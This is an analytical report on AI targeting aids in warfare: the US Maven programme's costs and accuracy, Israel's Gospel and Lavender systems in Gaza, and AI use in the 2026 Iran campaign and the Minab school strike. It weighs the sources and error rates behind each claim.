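NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that NATO declared this version fully operational in August 2026 after extensive testing, and that about 550 personnel had used it in exercises at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre. The article gives no error rates from the tests.

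### Contract ceilings, requests and appropriations

News reports on Maven's cost often mix different kinds of figures. A contract ceiling is the most the government may order under it. A request is what the Pentagon asks Congress for, an appropriation is what Congress grants by law, and spending is what the Pentagon pays. The figures below are ceilings, plans and requests.

| Period | Amount | Type of figure | What it covers |
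|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $480 million over five years | Contract ceiling | Maven licences, at first for five combatant commands |
| May 2025 | $795 million more, for a total of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 | Contract ceiling | More Maven licences if commands want them |
| Fiscal 2025 | Over $103 million | Planned spending | Mission Command Applications, the budget programme that includes Maven |
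| Fiscal 2026 | Over $240 million | Planned spending | The same programme |
| Fiscal 2027 | Over $2 billion | Request to Congress | The same programme, with over $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven |
| Fiscal 2028 to 2031 | Over $1.9 billion a year | Planned future requests | The same programme |

*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that the first contract was meant to bring Maven to thousands of users. In 2025 the Army raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract so that it could order licences quickly later, but it did not buy any licences with the increase itself. DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* quotes an Army official as saying, "No acquisition decisions have been made."

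SpaceNews' *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* reported in April 2026 that the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request sought $2.3 billion over the next five years for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system that links intelligence to weapons. It compared this with nearly $1.3 billion in funding through 2029, but the $1.3 billion was the contract's spending ceiling.

The $2.3 billion is most likely the amount for one year and covers both Maven and the Joint Fires Network. CSIS lists that amount for the two systems as part of the fiscal 2027 request. The five-year reading does not fit the budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026), which show at least $9.6 billion for Mission Command Applications over five years. That total includes more than $2 billion in fiscal 2027 and more than $1.9 billion in each of the next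 four years.

The request for Mission Command Applications is more than eight times the amount planned for the year before. Officials attribute the increase to Maven's change from a quickly fielded product to a permanent programme. Part of the increase may therefore reflect a change in who pays, since the armed services and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency also had their own contracts for Maven. Early budgets probably also understated the cost. Probasco found that some companies worked on Maven at a loss or before they had a signed contract.

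The sums for fiscal 2027 were still requests in mid-November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year, because Congress had not settled them. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 34 votes to 27 on 24 June, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026). By August, three of the four House and Senate committees that handle defence had marked up the Pentagon's proposal (McDougall, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*, 2026). On 15 November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft awaiting committee debate.

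Several larger or more recent figures should not be added to Maven's total. The Pentagon's 2027 proposal includes an estimated $58.5 billion related to AI of every kind. Palantir's agreement with the Army, worth up to $10 billion, covers software in general. Investment analysts think Maven money probably flows through it, but the ceiling is little guide to Maven's share. In August 2026 Feinberg ordered up to $243.9 million for Palantir services. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*, reports that Feinberg's memo describes the services as help with delays in producing and maintaining munitions but does not name the products.

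### Ukraine, Britain and China

Other armed forces are building similar systems, but their costs are harder to compare. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that Ukraine's Delta, like Maven, is used mostly for decisions about targets. Ukraine developed Delta during a war on its territory, whereas the XVIII Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven largely through exercises. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe China as experimenting with systems for both battlefield and strategic decisions, which does not mean that Chinese commanders rely on them. They give no costs for either country.

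In 2025 Britain's Ministry of Defence promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. The British Army tested a prototype targeting system called Asgard in Estonia the same year. The £1 billion commitment covers the whole network, not only advisory software, so it is not directly comparable with the $1.5 billion request for access to Maven.

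### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven is a comparison of staff numbers. Probasco wrote in 2024 that the XVIII Airborne Corps had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which handled targets needing a fast response. Many people consider the Iraq cell the most efficient in US military history. The corps' cell had about 20 people, while the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

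The comparison comes from a joint project by CSET, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the corps. The corps supplied data from Maven and let the researchers attend training. Between June 2023 and February 2024 they interviewed people involved with the system, and in June 2023 they watched a development exercise. Outside researchers took part, but they used data from the organisation whose success they were describing.

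Probasco does not define "performance". It could mean the number of targets per hour, the time per target, the share correctly identified, or some mixture. She gives no error rates. Her paper is mainly about how the Army and its contractors built the software, and she says that details of its use are not suitable for publication while it is in service. That reason is understandable, but without those details outsiders cannot check the result.

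Sources also disagree about the date. CSIS dates the result to the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say the 20 soldiers did the work in 2022.

The claim has also become stronger in later accounts. In the earlier wording, the Iraq cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, but by 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco were writing that 20 people had done work that "required" 2,000. The earlier wording could include people who supported the Iraq cell from outside it, whereas the 20 are only those inside the corps' cell. If so, a fair comparison would also count the people who supported the corps, including the engineers at the exercises and those who built and maintained the recognition software. The saving could still be very large, but the ratio would be smaller than 100 to 1.

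The two teams also worked in different conditions. The Iraq cell operated in wartime against people trying to hide or escape, while the corps was exercising with simulated or practice targets. Almost two decades of progress in satellites, communications and computing separate them, so the comparison cannot show how much of the saving came from Maven. A better test would have the same staff work through the same exercise with and without Maven.

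Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco now use the ratio as a benchmark for other work. They propose similar software, not yet built, for supplying artillery ammunition and for the Joint Air Tasking Cycle, the 72-hour process for planning air missions. They expect access to data to be a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Much of the information is in separate spreadsheets and slides, and the Army's supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Software that combines such reports can save a planner hours of work, but the resulting plan will still be wrong unless the software also finds the mistakes in them.

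### How well Maven recognises objects

In test results published in early 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts from the XVIII Airborne Corps. The software had been trained mainly on desert images and did worse in other surroundings. These figures are more than two years old, and developers have kept revising the system. CSIS says that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the 2023–24 exercises, but gives no newer accuracy rate.

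In a test like that one, the accuracy of an analyst who accepted every label from the software would fall from 84% to 60%. An army might still have good reason to use the software, because analysts may not have time to examine every image. The technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the company's imagery.

Suppose 1,000 launchers are spread evenly across a large set of images, and analysts can view only a tenth of the images. If they recognise 84% of the launchers they see, they find 84. Software that searches every image and recognises 60% of the launchers marks 600. If analysts then check those marks and confirm 84% of them, they find 504 launchers, six times as many as they would have found without the software.

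The same check must also filter out false marks. Suppose the software marks 5,000 harmless objects as targets and the analysts correctly reject 84% of them. They would approve the other 800, which is more than the 504 real targets. If the software wrongly marked only 50 objects, they would approve eight. A commander cannot work out from a single accuracy rate of 60% which of these situations is closer to the truth, because the rate does not separate launchers that the software missed from trucks that it wrongly marked.

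### Speed and the quality of decisions

Army leaders hope that Maven will help units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour on whether to strike or reject a target. If 20 people split the decisions equally and each decision needed only one person, they would have 72 seconds for each. That is close to the minute available to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. If one commander had to approve all 1,000, the commander would have 3.6 seconds for each. Some decisions need little thought, and software can prepare the evidence beforehand, but the goal of 1,000 does not define what makes a decision high-quality.

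Faster work also increases the number of mistakes unless the error rate falls in proportion. A staff that approves 100 targets a day with a 2% error rate makes two mistakes a day. At 1,000 targets a day, the same rate produces 20. To keep the total at two, the staff would have to reduce its error rate to 0.2%.

Speed can also improve decisions, because a staff that finishes its routine work early can spend the time looking for civilians or questioning a doubtful identification. A large staff does not guarantee careful checking, as Skitka's experiments with pairs of students showed. Maven's effect on the error rate depends partly on whether commanders use the time it saves to check targets or to process more of them.

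CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but cites no test of either. The most direct test would be to give trained staffs a mix of real and false targets, with and without Maven, and count how many false ones they approved and real ones they rejected. The Scarlet Dragon exercise seems well suited to this, because its organisers can know which targets are real. They could also vary the time available to see when errors began to rise.

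Probasco reports that the programme hired MORSE Corporation to evaluate the software continuously during development, but she publishes none of the results. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed Project Maven in 2022 and found that its managers had monitored their contracts successfully, but that finding concerns procurement rather than targeting. Maven will have been in use for years by fiscal 2027, when new money will "establish rigorous testing and evaluation standards", according to officials in that year's budget documents.

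## Israel's Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza after 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. Much of the public information about the two systems comes from intelligence officers who spoke to journalists anonymously, whereas most public information about Maven comes from officials and from researchers who worked with the Army. The Israeli military denies the officers' most serious allegations.

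### Gospel for buildings, Lavender for people

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes physical objects such as tunnels, rocket launchers and houses as possible targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) says the software combines data from many sources and suggests which objects an analyst should research for links to an armed group. The IDF first used Gospel in an operation in 2021. Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said in 2023 that the machine had produced 100 targets a day, whereas people had at times produced 50 a year.

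Kochavi's figure of 50 targets a year may not be a fair comparison. *'A mass assassination factory'*, an investigation that +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published in November 2023, quotes him but also reports that Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 2014. Analysts would have needed a century to find that many at 50 a year. Kochavi may have meant quiet periods between wars, or only one type of target.

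+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a second investigation with Local Call, describes Lavender as software that learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. The Washington Post, which investigated both systems in December 2024, reported that a person's score could rise for sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or for often changing address and phone number.

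The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the military has no AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. The first claim may be a dispute about words, since a database can store a score for each person. The second is harder to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by an Israeli officer identified as Colonel Yoav, who headed an intelligence unit's data science centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." +972 obtained footage of the lecture and treats it as a hint at Lavender, so the lecture is good evidence that the military had such software but weaker evidence about Lavender itself.

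The two systems also overlap. A house can become a Gospel target because of who lives in it, and the Post reports that estimates from other algorithms fed into Gospel.

### From a recommendation to a strike

In the IDF's account, a suggestion from the software only starts the process. A trained analyst examines the suggestion and the sources behind it, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. Other officers add legal, operational and humanitarian assessments. A commander then decides whether to strike, and staff must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

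The officers who spoke to +972 described a much shorter route for suspected junior militants in the early weeks of the war:

1. Lavender rated people, and everyone above a chosen threshold became a potential target.
2. An officer checked that the person was male, for example by listening to a recording of his voice.
3. Tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when the person seemed to have entered his family home.
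4. Staff compared the number of civilians they expected to kill with the number the army allowed.
5. The air force bombed the house, usually with an unguided bomb, because guided ones were expensive and in short supply.

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of AI in target verification into legal qualification, which settles which kinds of people an army may attack; classification, which settles whether a given person is one of them; and identification or location, which settles whether the person in the house is the intended target. The officers' accounts include possible errors at all three stages. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers. The software sometimes flagged people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and a militant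 might have given his phone to his brother.

### What the witnesses knew

The six officers in the Lavender investigation had all served in the war and had first-hand involvement with AI used to generate targets. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, including an intelligence officer who said he had seen colleagues use AI to cut corners. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) drew on New York Times interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Most of these people were anonymous. Some may have spoken to more than one outlet, so the three investigations may not be independent.

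| Claim | Who made it | Direct knowledge | Israeli military's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people | Four of +972's six officers | Worked with AI-generated targets | Denies that a "kill list" existed |
| About 10% of those marked were wrong | +972's officers | Reported an internal check; it is unclear whether any of them carried it out | Says the tools reduce errors, but gives no rate |
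| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each person | "B.", a senior officer | Described his own work | Says analysts must examine each target independently |
| The army cut the required human-derived intelligence from two pieces to one | Two people who spoke to the Post | "Familiar with the efforts" | Says an officer must sign off on every recommendation |
| Some soldiers attacked with no corroboration | The Post's intelligence officer | Says he witnessed shortcuts | Says no tool can be the sole basis for a target |
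| In some units, a listing in Lavender was enough | Three officers, in Kingsley | Served in the military; their exact roles are not public | Says this was never policy and superiors would have overruled it |
| Officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike | A military order, in Kingsley | Officers who knew the order confirmed its content | Accepts that the rules changed, but says they were lawful |

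The military's denials do not always address what the officers said. The IDF calls it "completely false" that AI autonomously selected targets, and kept that wording when it updated its statement in October 2026, but +972's officers said that people approved the targets with hardly any checking. The IDF's statement also deals mainly with what its procedures require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if units broke or reinterpreted the rules. Kingsley's findings suggest that this happened, since at least eight officers said that the amount of verification varied from unit to unit. Some units confirmed that someone was a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing.

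Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

Later reporting did not settle the dispute. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025), based on internal documents and interviews with current and former Israeli officials, found that faulty data and flawed algorithms could lead to the wrong targets being selected. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the evidence suggests gains in speed more than in accuracy, but that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the IDF gives outsiders access to its systems.

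### The 10% error rate

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked by hand a random sample of several hundred names from Lavender's lists and judged 90% of them correct, which is the source of the error rate. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence.

A 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, but the true number could be quite different. B. said that 37,000 was a peak and that the total depended on where staff set the threshold. They lowered it on days when they ran short of targets. A lower threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them, so the error rate on those days was probably above 10%.

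It is also unclear what counted as correct. +972 first describes the check as measuring "affiliation with Hamas" and later membership of its military wing. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force, so a police officer might be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing.

Even an accurate list would not prevent every mistake. B. said the most common error occurred when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", whom the army then bombed at home with his family. Checking names against intelligence files would probably miss this, because the name could be correct even though a different man was in the house.

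Confirming that the target was male did little to reduce the error rate. If 100 of 1,000 marked people are wrongly marked and 20 of those 100 are women, the check removes only those 20. That leaves 80 errors among 980 people, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 8%.

### The 20-second claim

B. estimated that he spent 20 seconds on each person at the stage of confirming that the target was male. He said that a strike still depended on an examination of collateral damage. A follow-up article in +972 Magazine broadened the claim, attributing the figure to "intelligence officers" in the plural and describing it as the time they took to sign off on individual strikes.

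The Post's sources said that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. But another person told the Post that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This supports B.'s account of what was checked, though not of how long it took. The accounts may describe different units or different weeks.

+972's sources disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One officer, E., said it went on for only the first week or two of the war. Others said permission to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war, which would leave almost no overlap between the two. But another source recalled that staff added tens of thousands of Lavender's names to the tracking programs weeks later, around the time of the ground invasion. Without dated records, outsiders can't tell how many strikes followed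 the shortest route.

### Three explanations for quick approval

An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds may trust the software too much, or may be following orders that require no longer review. Or commanders may already have decided how many civilian deaths they will accept, which leaves the officer less to weigh before each strike.

B.'s testimony gives some evidence of over-trust. He said he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But he also said he had "zero added value as a human", so he knew his check was not a serious one. In an experiment, the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues found no evidence of automation bias in participants' decisions to approve strikes, though Shereshevsky cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations.

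The testimony about orders is more extensive. +972's sources said that the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order, and that the protocol handled mistakes "statistically". Five officers told the Times that superiors encouraged many of their colleagues to propose a certain number of targets each day. B.'s figures also suggest that time was not the only constraint. If he checked 60 people a day at 20 seconds each, the work took 20 minutes. He may have had many other duties, but the checks seem to have been short more because of what the army required than because better ones would have taken too long.

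Responsibility also depends on what each person could see. The Post reports that an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, so an analyst who never did might meet the definition of automation bias proposed by Jovchevski and colleagues. Senior commanders received reports that did not distinguish algorithms' findings from people's. A commander who does not know that advice came from a machine may rely on it too much, but not because of trust in machines.

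The evidence is strongest for the third explanation, the permitted level of civilian harm. Kingsley reports that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October, about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender, allowed officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians per strike and to target the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier conflicts, officers could sometimes risk five civilian deaths, and only rarely ten or more. +972's sources said that a fixed number saved time because nobody had to weigh each junior militant's importance against the expected deaths. The IDF denies making such assessments by category.

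The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, shows why the explanations for the civilian deaths need to be considered separately. When Israel bombed his home in 2014, it first telephoned neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023, it struck without warning while he was visiting his siblings, killing him and 20 members of his extended family. He was the intended target, so a longer check of his identity would not have saved his relatives.

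A limit on civilian deaths also works only if the estimate of how many people are in the building is accurate. Kingsley describes a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors, used phone activity to estimate how many residents had left each one, and assumed that every building in a sector had emptied at the same rate. If 80% of a sector's residents had left, the model would count about three people in a house that had 16 before the war. On 16 November 2023, an Israeli strike aimed at a tunnel hit a house with 16 pre-war residents in a largely empty part of Gaza City. According to two survivors, 52 people were sheltering there and at least 42 died. An officer relying on the model's estimate could have approved such a strike without exceeding the limit.

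Dated orders and the software's usage logs would help to tell the explanations apart. If officers over-trusted Lavender, they should open the evidence less often for its names than for names from human sources under the same orders, and continue to do so after being told to check more. If orders were responsible, the whole unit would spend less time checking from the day the rule was loosened and more when it was tightened. If the permitted harm mattered most, approvals would follow changes in that limit whether a person or a machine had proposed the target. One such change came on 5 November 2023, when officers began to need special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

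Some of the necessary records may not exist. Eleven officers told the Times that even reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilians killed.

In The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), Sir David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that if things were going wrong, the cause was the wrong rules set by people, not malfunctioning machines. He also warned against jumping to conclusions, because the military had given no independent access to its system. The testimony supports him on the importance of the rules, but the misidentified phone users and the house in Gaza City suggest that bad data also did harm.

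### Faster target production and restraint

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, have described a risk that would remain even if every identification were correct and every strike lawful. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises their argument. The law of armed conflict forbids some attacks but never requires an army to carry out all those it permits. Armies have usually attacked less than the law allows, partly for moral or practical reasons and partly because they could not find every lawful target. Software that finds targets much faster weakens that last limit and brings practice closer to the legal maximum.

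The rule of proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage for each attack, but it does not limit the total harm across attacks. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. If the army struck every target and each strike killed two civilians, civilian deaths would rise from 200 to 36,500 a year, even though no single strike would be less proportionate.

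Shereshevsky and Shany consider tightening the rule for strikes that rely on such software. The law could presume a strike illegal if expected civilian harm passed a fixed threshold, or permit these strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that states would struggle to agree on what "high-value" means, and that a defender might respond by placing more fighters among civilians.

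The main reply is that a state intent on widespread destruction might strike just as widely without the software. Shereshevsky treats this as an open question and describes the argument about restraint as theoretical. Figures that +972 collected on Israel's campaigns in Gaza give a rough idea of the change in pace.

| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
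| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Israel struck targets no faster in its 2021 campaign, the first in which it used Gospel, than in those of 2008–09 and 2012. The pace jumped in 2023, when the army had also changed its rules on whom it could attack and how many civilians it could endanger. The pace was highest at the beginning, when Israel struck 2,687 targets in five days, or 537 a day, compared with about 410 a day over the next 30 days. In those first days the air force was working through a list compiled before the war. Gospel may have helped to fill that list, but the army did not need to generate hundreds of new targets a day to begin bombing at that rate.

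Software more plausibly affected how long the bombing could continue. Intelligence sources told +972 that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets of military value after ten days to three weeks. In 2023 it used up much of its list of vetted targets within days, according to 11 officers and officials in Kingsley's account, and intelligence staff then used automated systems to find more. This fits Shany and Shereshevsky's argument, but the decision to treat every low-ranking fighter as a target also created tens of thousands of potential targets. Without the software, the army might have run out of targets again or bombed on even weaker evidence.

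The supply of bombs can still limit attacks when targets are plentiful. E. said the army stopped attacking junior militants mainly to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

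## The 2026 air campaign against Iran and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and, with help from Maven, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On the same day, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. US officials have told reporters that the military was working from outdated intelligence about the site. The Pentagon has not released its findings, and no public evidence shows whether AI had any part in choosing the school.

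### AI in the campaign

US Central Command has confirmed that it used AI but has given few details. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in a video on 11 March that "a variety of advanced AI tools" was helping his forces sift through data. Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI* quotes him as saying that the tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or even days, and that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. In those remarks he did not name a product or say which tasks now took seconds.

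The more specific claims come from journalists and outside analysts. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) describes Claude as helping planners sort the information in Maven and decide on targets and priorities. The first-day figure in both articles comes from the same Washington Post report of 4 March, so they do not confirm it independently.

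Claude was probably not the only language model involved. In *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*, Akram-Boshar (2026) reports that the administration said it had used Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company, to enable strikes on Iran. The administration said this while defending Musk's data centre in a federal lawsuit. According to Kane and Chaudhry, on 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply advanced AI models to its most secret networks from one to eight. Anyone investigating a particular strike would therefore have to establish which model, if any, the staff were using that day.

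### One target every 86 seconds

Sources describe the first day's total differently. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis, O'Connor (2026) writes that the joint US-Israeli attack struck more than 1,000 targets, while Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command generated and prioritised about that many. O'Connor's count may include Israeli strikes and sites that analysts had listed long before the war. A staff can also generate targets that are never attacked.

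A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one about every 86 seconds. This is not a measure of how long anyone spent reviewing each target, which also depends on how many people shared the work and when they began.

| Assumption | Review time per target |
|---|---|
| One person reviews all 1,000 targets within the 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| Twenty people divide the targets and work for all 24 hours | 29 minutes |
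| The same 20 people do the work in advance, over 30 eight-hour days | 4.8 hours |

The actual time spent on each target probably varied widely. Analysts can study a naval base for years before a war, but they may have only minutes to assess a mobile launcher. Eighty-six seconds would be an upper limit only if one commander personally approved every target during the first day, and the public accounts do not give the number of commanders who shared that job.

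The pace fell after the first day. Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. O'Connor reports that 13,000 targets had been hit after one month, or about 430 a day. By either count, the first day's pace was more than twice the average. A list prepared before the war, like the one Israel used in Gaza in 2023, would help to explain the fast start.

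Kane and Chaudhry say the initial pace was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison cannot isolate the effect of AI, because the two campaigns also differed in weapons, aircraft and targets. Kane and Chaudhry also cite the book *Project Maven* for the claim that the programme has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day, or one every 17 seconds.

Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that his target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking US forces in November.

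### The school and the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Just Security notes that the naval buildings were a lawful military target and that the main factual dispute is about the school building. The New York Times (2026) reported that the school was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that the site had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

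The building had therefore been separate from the base for nine to 13 years when the missile struck. The military's information was not necessarily that old, because an analyst could have reviewed the entry since then and missed the change.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 deaths, and Common Dreams at least 175. Iranian state media reported the highest count, 168 children and 14 adults.

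Press reports, mostly based on anonymous officials, give a partial account of how the school became a target:

1. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps to develop targets, supplied a code that labelled the school building as military, according to The New York Times.
2. Officers at Central Command used the outdated data to produce coordinates for the strike. TRT World attributes this to the same newspaper's sources.
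3. The Pentagon's software for developing targets carried warnings that the intelligence needed checking again, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts from CNN's reporting.
4. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported this for CNN in July 2026.

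It is unclear whether the warnings appeared before or after officers produced the coordinates. The reports do not name the commanders who gave approval. In March, investigators did not fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. If so, someone had already recorded the correct information, but the people who approved the strike either did not see it or were not persuaded by it.

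### The unpublished investigation

The military quickly realised that it had probably hit the school. Cohen reports that within a week analysts had finished the first two stages of a standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts normally review all the relevant images and intelligence to establish what happened.

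A US official told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The Pentagon gave that investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a report in April. Central Command then kept the report to examine it further because, the official said, the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

One of CNN's sources gave a less charitable reason, saying the Pentagon was "in damage control". A year earlier, the Defense Intelligence Agency had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. The source said leaders did not want a repeat, and rejected the official's argument that the two reviews could not run at the same time. CNN's report does not cite a document that would settle either point.

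Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. As of 2 July, his administration had still not directly accepted responsibility, according to an Associated Press reconstruction (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Common Dreams reports that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, confronted Cooper over this. On 13 July, members of Congress called on the Pentagon to release the findings of the investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

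### Old data and ignored warnings

Outdated intelligence has the most support of the proposed causes. The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people and concluded that an intelligence error on the target list probably led to the strike, in a March report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). CNN and The New York Times reported much the same, although all three may have spoken to some of the same officials. The satellite images also show that the building no longer matched its military label.

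Two of CNN's sources said that, for "expediency," commanders ignored the software's warnings about old data as they rushed to provide targets for the start of the war. If that is correct, old data alone cannot explain the strike, because military leaders overrode a working safeguard.

CNN's account complicates the claim that the military relied too heavily on AI, which O'Connor lists among the causes reported in the press. In that account, people gave too little weight to a correct warning from a machine. The reported motive was haste, not distrust of the software, so "algorithm aversion" describes it poorly. The same commanders could also have trusted another program too much, such as one that ranked the school as an important target.

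If nearly every Iranian site carried a warning, the warnings would have done little to help commanders identify the sites most likely to be wrong. Checking them all might still have been possible. Suppose 600 of the first 1,000 targets had warnings and each took an analyst two hours to check. Forty analysts working ten hours a day would have finished in three days. The United States chose when to begin the war, and the school was not going to move, so the officers responsible had more time than the Patriot crew, who had one minute to decide about an approaching aircraft.

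Delay can be a military disadvantage, for example by giving the enemy time to prepare. Commanders could have avoided some of that disadvantage by striking the checked targets first and the others later. The public reports do not explain why commanders did not postpone strikes on the sites with warnings.

There is also some evidence of neglect higher up. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the department had begun shutting down its programme for reducing civilian harm, which the law required it to keep. The timing makes a connection with Minab plausible, but nobody has shown that a particular cut removed a check that would have saved the school.

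Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a statement from 12 March, argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of armed conflict requires. The later reports of ignored warnings strengthen that argument, because a commander whose own software flags the intelligence for rechecking has a reason to doubt it.

### The possible role of AI

On 12 March, Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Common Dreams published their questions, but none of the later reports includes an answer.

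Anthropic has not supplied one either. According to a summary by Amnesty International USA, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know whether or how Anthropic's software had helped to select targets in Iran, and that a human made the final decision. Amnesty accused him of shifting the blame to the military. Amodei may not have known, since a company can supply a model for a secret network without seeing how officers use it.

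In the reported sequence, the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled the building as military and Central Command officers produced the coordinates, so AI need not have found the school. Maven or Claude could later have moved the site up a list or described it in a summary. The software would then have repeated an existing mistake and perhaps made it look more credible. Kane and Chaudhry worry that people will trust language models too much because the models write fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. They describe this as a general risk and present no evidence that it happened at Minab.

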